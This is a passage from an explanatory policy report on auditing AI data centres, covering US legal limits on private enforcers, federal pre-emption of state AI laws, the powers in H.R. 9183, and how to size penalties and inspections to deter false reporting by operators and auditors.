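Contractors that lie about their security can face a lawsuit even without a third-party assessment. The False Claims Act lets the US government sue companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment, and employees who report them can receive part of the money. On 3 November 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. The department had accused them of claiming payment while knowing they had not met security rules in their contracts, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government did not have to identify a cyberattack or leak.

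Large contractors can also preserve the audit requirement by imposing it on their own suppliers. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, 78% of contractors were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Only 23% of the large contractors said they were relaxing their demands on suppliers. Redspin sells these assessments, and its respondents may have been keener on them than most contractors are. Still, a data centre tenant like Oracle could similarly demand an audit from the building's operator after the government had stopped asking for one.

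### What private enforcers may do under US law

NERC and The Cyber AB are private organisations, and US courts limit the government work that such bodies can do. The limits depend on whether the body writes rules, enforces them or imposes fines.

#### Writing rules

In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal companies set wages and working hours for their competitors. Four years later it accepted a system in which private coal boards proposed prices and a public commission decided whether to adopt them. In 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, allowing a private company to help run a fund for telephone and internet services because the public regulator kept control of the decisions.

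A private body can therefore draft a PUE limit of 1.3, but a US agency should have the power to change it before it becomes law. An agency that had to accept every draft would have a much weaker case in court.

#### Investigating and punishing

Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority in 2020 to write and enforce national rules against doping and unsafe tracks. The authority is private, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the FTC had too little control over the authority's rules. A month later, Congress gave the FTC power to change them.

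Courts then disagreed about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023. The Fifth Circuit next accepted the new arrangement for writing rules but ruled that the authority could not enforce them, because it could search premises, demand documents and impose sanctions before the FTC became involved. The Eighth Circuit then agreed with the Sixth in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. Anyone who wants to give a private data-centre body similar powers would need to check what those courts have decided since.

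In a similar case in November 2024, another appeals court stopped FINRA, a private body that oversees US stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Winning a later appeal does little for a firm that has already had to close. If removal from a list would put a data-centre auditor out of business, the public regulator should likewise confirm the decision before it takes effect.

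Calling a data-centre board private would not guarantee its independence. Congress called the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, a private corporation, but the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government in 2010. The law had allowed the SEC to dismiss PCAOB members only for serious reasons, and the SEC's own commissioners were also protected from dismissal. The Court decided that this put the PCAOB too far from the president's control, so it removed the members' protection and left the rest of the PCAOB's powers in place.

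#### When a fine needs a jury

The SEC accused hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm of fraud, tried the case before its own judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that Jarkesy and his firm had a right to a jury, because the penalty was meant to punish and the accusation resembled the fraud claims that people have long been able to bring in ordinary courts.

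Agencies can still impose some fines without a jury. The Court left in place a 1977 ruling that let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces, because Congress had created safety duties unlike those in traditional lawsuits. A fine for failing to install a water meter would probably be closer to the workplace case, while a fine for deliberately inventing the readings would be more like Jarkesy's.

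Two appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about fines on telephone companies. One cancelled AT&T's fine because the regulator had decided the case without a jury. The other upheld Verizon's because Verizon could have had a jury trial by refusing to pay and waiting for the government to sue. The Supreme Court took up the dispute in January 2026, so anyone drafting a penalty should rely on its ruling rather than on either appeals court's decision.

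Withdrawing a permit or ending a contract is less likely to cause this problem, because *Jarkesy* concerned a financial penalty. The operator would normally still have the right to know the reasons and contest them.

For a federal data-centre scheme, the safest division of work would be:

1. A private body drafts the standard.
2. A public agency invites comments, makes any changes and adopts the standard as its own rule.
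3. Accredited auditors examine the sites and send their reports to the agency.
4. The agency decides whether an operator has broken the rule.
5. For a large fine over false figures, the agency sues in federal court, where the operator can ask for a jury.

States have more freedom in one respect, because the federal right to a jury in civil cases doesn't apply in state courts. But state constitutions set their own limits. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that collected money from cotton growers to fight boll weevils. A Texas law that let a trade association collect fees from data centres and punish them could be challenged on the same grounds.

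### The threat of federal pre-emption

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. A court can also find a conflict if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

The Trump administration wants to limit state rules on AI. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI", as Latham & Watkins report. He also ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new law that overrides it.

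Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, another attempt to override them, would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations" on the most advanced AI, according to the office of its co-author Jay Obernolte, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

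California's and Illinois's laws on auditing AI developers are the most vulnerable to being overridden by federal law. If Congress banned states from requiring audits of AI models, the yearly audit in Illinois would probably end, while California's voluntary scheme might survive, depending on the wording of the ban. A state audit of a data centre's water meter would be harder to challenge, because states have long regulated land, water and local electricity service. The December 2025 order said that the administration's proposed national law should not override state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general changes to permitting rules.

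A state can reduce the risk by putting its rules for buildings and its rules for AI models in separate statutes. If a court struck down the model audits, the water and energy audits would continue. Conditions on the state's own purchases are also relatively safe because the state is acting as a customer.

Federal law can also explicitly preserve state powers. The 2005 electricity law lets states protect the reliability of their own electricity service as long as they don't contradict a federal standard. A federal data-centre law could set minimum audit requirements and explicitly allow states to set stricter ones. Operators would prefer a single national limit and could reasonably argue that separate state rules would duplicate work, but a weak national limit could leave a dry state unable to protect its water.

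### An exercise: which powers does H.R. 9183 grant?

H.R. 9183, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026, would require yearly reports from large AI data centres. Don Beyer introduced it on 8 June for himself and Nanette Barragán, and it went to two House committees (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, 2026). Its official title refers to a study, a consortium and a reporting system.

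According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers any facility or connected group of facilities above 50 megawatts that houses equipment for training or running AI. Without the words "connected group", an operator could divide a 90-megawatt campus into two 45-megawatt buildings and report nothing. Operators would report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the "full range of environmental impacts".

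The table applies the bill to a site like Abilene. "Apparently not" means Broadband Breakfast mentions no such power, so a reader should confirm the answer in the bill's text.

| Power | Does the bill grant it? | Effect at a site like Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Compel yearly reports | Yes | Crusoe would have to report as the operator |
| Publish the reports | Yes, except confidential commercial information | Neighbours might see the site's water use, unless the EPA accepted that it was confidential |
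| Set the method of measurement | Partly: a consortium would develop standards | Crusoe might choose its own method until the standards were ready |
| Punish a missing report | Yes, after six months, but the bill sets no amount | Crusoe couldn't tell how much a missing report would cost |
| Punish a false report | Apparently not | The EPA would need another law |
| Require an independent audit | Apparently not | Crusoe would report its own figures |
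| Approve or remove auditors | Apparently not | There would be no auditors to approve |
| Enter the site and check its meters | Apparently not | The EPA would need another law or Crusoe's consent |
| Compel the tenant or AI developer | Apparently not | Oracle and OpenAI could refuse to give Crusoe their figures |
| Limit energy or water use | Apparently not | Crusoe could report any amount and still comply |
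| Pay for enforcement | No additional funds | The EPA would have to take staff from other work |
| Override state laws | No such provision | Texas could impose stricter duties |

Suppose Crusoe's report is due on 1 March. If Crusoe sends nothing, the EPA must first ask it to correct the failure and could impose a penalty from 1 September. If Crusoe reports on time but leaves out half of its water use, the penalty for missing reports wouldn't apply. Another federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a government agency, but prosecutors would have to prove that Crusoe knew the figure was false.

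Under existing clean-air law, the EPA could enter a site with gas turbines to check their emissions. That power might not allow its inspectors to read the electricity meter in the server room.

The bill would therefore create a reporting duty but not an audit regime. To create an audit regime, Congress would need to add most of the powers missing from the table. If it added a penalty for false reports, the safest course after *Jarkesy* would be to let the EPA sue in federal court, because the offence would resemble fraud.

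Another bill introduced in the U.S. Congress would make operators of data centres of 25 megawatts or more report directly to the state where the data centre stands. The House passed a separate bill, H.R. 9340, by 417 votes to 3 in September, but Senate Democrats blocked it. It would direct state regulators only to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of their grid upgrades, and a state could decide against it.

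H.R. 9183 is unlikely to become law soon. All unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the bill's sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control the House, which improves its chances there, but it would still need to pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

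## Setting inspections and penalties

H.R. 9183 would let the EPA penalize operators that fail to report, but it doesn't set the size of the penalty. To set it, legislators have to estimate how much an operator can gain by breaking the rule and how likely the regulator is to find out.

### The basic calculation

A penalty deters an operator that cares only about money if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

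Suppose an operator hides half of its water use and so avoids building a $5 million treatment plant. If the maximum fine is $3 million, inspections alone can't deter this, because even if inspectors caught every false report, the operator would still be $2 million better off. With a fine of $20 million, inspectors would need to catch more than one false report in four to deter it.

The regulator could also order the operator to build the plant after all. With the smaller fine, getting caught would then cost $8 million, and the necessary detection rate would be about 63%. Any penalty law should therefore take away the gain as well as impose a fine.

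Losing permission to operate costs much more than a fine. If the site earns $2 million a day, a 30-day suspension costs $60 million, and a chance of detection just above 1 in 12 should be enough to deter violations. But a suspension cuts off the site's customers, which may include hospitals and banks, so the regulator may be reluctant to order one. If operators expect it to suspend only one in 20 of the offenders it catches, the expected cost of being caught falls to $3 million, the same as the fine that was too small.

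Regulators also have to collect the penalties they impose. OPIS's *EU Commission Failing to Enforce EU ETS Non-Compliance Penalties, FoIs Show* describes a Hungarian coal plant, ISD Power, that surrendered allowances for only about 8% of its emissions from 2019 to 2023. It built up more than €655 million in missing allowances and fines and is now in liquidation. Closing it earlier would have hurt the country's largest steelworks, which bought its electricity. OPIS doesn't report whether that influenced the government.

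A data-centre company could likewise put each site in a separate subsidiary with few assets. The regulator should require a deposit or a guarantee from the parent company before the site opens.

### Penalties in Illinois and the EU

Illinois can fine large AI developers that skip their compulsory audit up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same limits for lying about catastrophic risks and for breaking the developer's own safety framework. These penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of revenue for a first violation and less than 0.6% for a later one. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a $3 million fine is 0.006% of revenue.

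If the state's Attorney General proved three violations, the maximum total penalty would be $7 million, enough to outweigh a $5 million gain if detection were likely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the penalties mirror New York's.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The Commission can fine a provider that deliberately or negligently gives it misleading information or refuses it access to a model.

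#### The penalty for each tonne

The EU Emissions Trading System imposes a fine of €100, rising with inflation, for each tonne of emissions not covered by allowances, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. In Germany, the fine for 2023 was €128.71 per tonne. The penalty applies automatically, regardless of mitigating circumstances, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Publication in the Dutch Journal of Energy Law*.

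But this penalty is for failing to surrender allowances, and an operator can avoid it by deliberately under-reporting its emissions. Germany's emissions-trading authority, DEHSt (2024), explains that it can't charge the penalty if the operator surrendered enough allowances to match its verified report, even if that report later turns out to be wrong. The operator still owes the missing allowances and may face a separate fine of up to €500,000 for a deliberately false report, or up to €50,000 for a careless one.

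Suppose the gas-burning data centre in the earlier example deliberately leaves out 20,000 tonnes, saving €1.5 million. If it reported those tonnes but didn't pay for them, it would owe the allowances plus a penalty of about €2.6 million. If it were caught leaving them out, it would owe the allowances plus at most €500,000. The authority would have to catch more than 75% of such lies to make them unprofitable, or 97% if the operator could pass them off as carelessness. A data-centre law should punish a false figure more severely than a late payment.

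#### Which of these apply to a data centre

| Rule | Who pays | Maximum | Does it apply to a data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | AI developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No, only to a developer that uses one |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, only to a provider that uses one |
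| EU emissions penalty | Operators that surrender too few allowances | €100 per tonne, plus inflation | Yes, if the site burns fuel in large enough equipment |

At a site like Stargate Abilene, the first two kinds of penalty could apply to OpenAI but not to Crusoe as the building's operator. None of the three kinds applies to reporting a false PUE or water figure.

Even the emissions penalty doesn't apply to some sites with many generators. Only generators of at least 3 megawatts of fuel input count towards the system's 20-megawatt threshold, according to guidance from techUK, a British industry body. A site with 100 generators, each just below 3 megawatts, would therefore be exempt. A data-centre rule should set its threshold by the site's total capacity, so that operators can't avoid it by buying smaller generators.

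#### A British fine for back-up generators

Regulators have occasionally fined data centres under emissions rules. In England, the Environment Agency's *Notice of a Civil Penalty* (2016) concerns Digital Realty, which had run back-up generators without an emissions permit for more than 18 months. The maximum penalty was £18,381.37, made up of the £17,506.07 in costs the company had avoided and a further 5% of that amount, meant to make the penalty exceed the gain.

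The agency reduced Digital Realty's penalty to £612.71 because the company had reported itself and cooperated, and because lacking the permit had cost it more under a different scheme than it saved. The reduction was sensible, since a company that expects the full penalty has little reason to report its own mistakes.

The formula would be too weak against a company that lied. A penalty 5% larger than the gain deters lying only if the chance of detection is above 95%.

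### How many reports to check

Suppose a regulator receives 461 reports, as many as there were projects in the Texas survey, and 23 of them are false. It has enough staff for 20 back-checks. If it chooses them at random, the chance that at least one false report is among the 20 is:

1 − (438/461 × 437/460 × … × 419/442) ≈ 65%

Each fraction is the chance that the next report chosen is honest, given that all the earlier ones were.

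An operator deciding whether to lie cares about the chance that its own report will be checked, rather than the 65%. That chance is only 20 in 461, or 4.3%. At that rate, the penalty would have to exceed $115 million to outweigh a $5 million gain, even if every check on a false report exposed the lie.

The regulator can do better by looking for suspicious reports first. For example, it could compare the water use each site reports with the water company's bills and the site's cooling design. Suppose this flags 60 reports, including 15 of the 23 false ones.

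| How the regulator uses its 20 back-checks | Chance of including a false report | Chance of a check on a false report on the list | Chance of a check on a false report not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 65% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| All from the list | Over 99% | 33% | 0% |
| 15 from the list, 5 from the rest | Over 99% | 25% | 1.2% |

Choosing all 20 from the list would catch the most false reports in the first year. But operators would eventually learn what makes a report look suspicious, and those that avoided it could lie without risk. The third option is better because it keeps some risk for everyone. The few random checks also help show what the list is missing, although the regulator would need several years of results to learn much.

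An inspector might visit a site with a false report and never find its second well, so none of these percentages is a chance of detection. If back-checks expose only half of the false reports they cover, the chance that 20 random checks catch at least one falls from 65% to about 40%, and the $115 million penalty would have to double.

### How New York City missed violations

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how far checks can fall short of detecting violations. It requires employers that use certain algorithms to help with hiring or promotion decisions to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

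In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results.

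If all 17 were real violations, the city found at most about 6% of them, even though it had all of those companies' audits. In this review, it didn't use its formal investigation workbook or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The true rate is uncertain because the state called the violations "potential", and the city doesn't accept that non-compliance is widespread. Even so, a company that broke one rule for a year would risk a fine of up to $547,500, and with a 6% chance of paying it, the expected fine would be only about $33,000.

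The city took the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published audits. An employer that had ignored the law and published nothing wouldn't have been included.

#### Why complaints weren't enough

The city relied mainly on complaints to find other violators, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

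Fixing the hotline would solve only part of the problem. A rejected applicant may not know that an algorithm was involved and usually can't tell whether the algorithm's audit was any good. Neighbours of a data centre can complain about noise, but they can't tell whether its reported PUE is accurate. They may notice that their wells are running dry without knowing which of several large users is responsible. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that operators are obeying the law.

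The city said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers help with AI audits, report that the city fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had found. Better training should help the city handle the complaints it gets, but companies that nobody complains about will still face little risk.

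A data-centre regulator should treat complaints as one source of leads and set aside staff for checks that don't depend on complaints. It should also test its inspectors occasionally by having a second team repeat their work, as the Comptroller did.

### A schedule for one site

Suppose a country has 40 large AI sites and back-checks eight at random each year. If a back-check exposes 80% of false figures, a site that lies has a 16% chance of detection. If the site gains $5 million by lying, getting caught must cost it more than $31 million to deter the lie. It would have to lose the $5 million gain and pay a fine of more than $26 million.

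A court might consider that fine excessive. The regulator could instead back-check 16 sites a year, with the eight extra checks costing $400,000 at $50,000 each. The chance of detection would rise to 32%, and the necessary total would fall to just under $16 million. More checks are probably the better choice, because operators are more likely to take a fine seriously if courts will uphold it.

The following schedule is for a site whose first audit finds an unmetered well. The regulator should adjust the periods to local law and set them before the first audit, so that an operator can't negotiate each one.

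| Time after the audit report | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | First audit | The auditor sends the same report to the operator and the regulator. |
| Days 1–60 | Correction period | The operator installs a meter, corrects its figures and pays any charges it owes. It pays no fine for an honest mistake that it fixes on time. |
| Days 61–90 | Back-check | Inspectors arrive unannounced, read the new meter and look for other wells. |
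| Day 120 | Publication | After considering the operator's reply, the regulator publishes the site's figures, the faults and any corrections, but no details that would help an attacker. |
| Day 150 | Fine | If the figures are still false, the regulator imposes a fine, or sues for one where the law requires a court. |
| Day 180 | Ban on expansion | If the operator still hasn't complied, it may not connect any more computers. |
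| Day 240 | Partial suspension | The site must cut its electricity use by 10%. |
| Day 365 | Full suspension | The site must shut down, after its customers have had time to move their work. |

Sites with clean first audits would stay in the random draw for back-checks. If inspectors found a deliberate lie at one of them, the regulator should skip the correction period and move to publication and the fine. Otherwise, an operator could lie every year and correct its figures only when caught.

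The partial suspension makes the threat more credible. For a site that earns $2 million a day, a 10% cut would cost about $6 million a month, which is more than the operator gained, and most of its customers could keep using the site. The operator could challenge each step in court, but the schedule should continue unless a judge orders a stop.

An operator shouldn't benefit from failing to report. DEHSt blocks such an operator from selling its emission allowances until it files a proper report or the authority has estimated the emissions itself. A data-centre regulator could make a deliberately high estimate of the site's water use and charge the operator on that basis until it provides a better figure.

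### When to punish the auditor

The violations that Greenberg Traurig lists under the Illinois law are all the developer's, so any penalty for an auditor that approved a false statement would have to come from another law. In Gujarat, auditors earned less if their readings differed too much from the back-checks. A data-centre regime needs a similar penalty, but it should distinguish poor work from discrepancies that arise by chance.

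The sanction needed to deter a lenient report depends on who chooses the auditor. If the operator does, the auditor might protect $1 million in future fees by being lenient. With a 16% chance of detection, the sanction would have to exceed $6 million to deter the auditor, which could bankrupt a small firm. If the regulator assigns auditors at random, most of that gain disappears and a much smaller sanction should work.

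The scheme owner should publish in advance how far a back-check may differ from the auditor's reading because of ordinary meter error. If the difference is larger, the regulator examines the auditor's working papers and applies this rule:

1. If the auditor did the required checks and the site changed afterwards, there is no sanction.
2. If the auditor skipped a required check, it repays its fee and pays for back-checks at three other sites it has audited.
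3. If this happens again within three years, the auditor gets no new work for a year.
4. If the auditor invented a reading or hid a conflict of interest, the regulator removes it from the approved list and refers the case to prosecutors.

The auditor should have a chance to reply before any sanction, and removal should take effect only after the public regulator has confirmed it. Other auditors should then repeat the removed firm's recent audits, starting with the sites where a false report could do the most harm. Until they finish, the firm's honest clients should be able to keep operating under their existing certificates.
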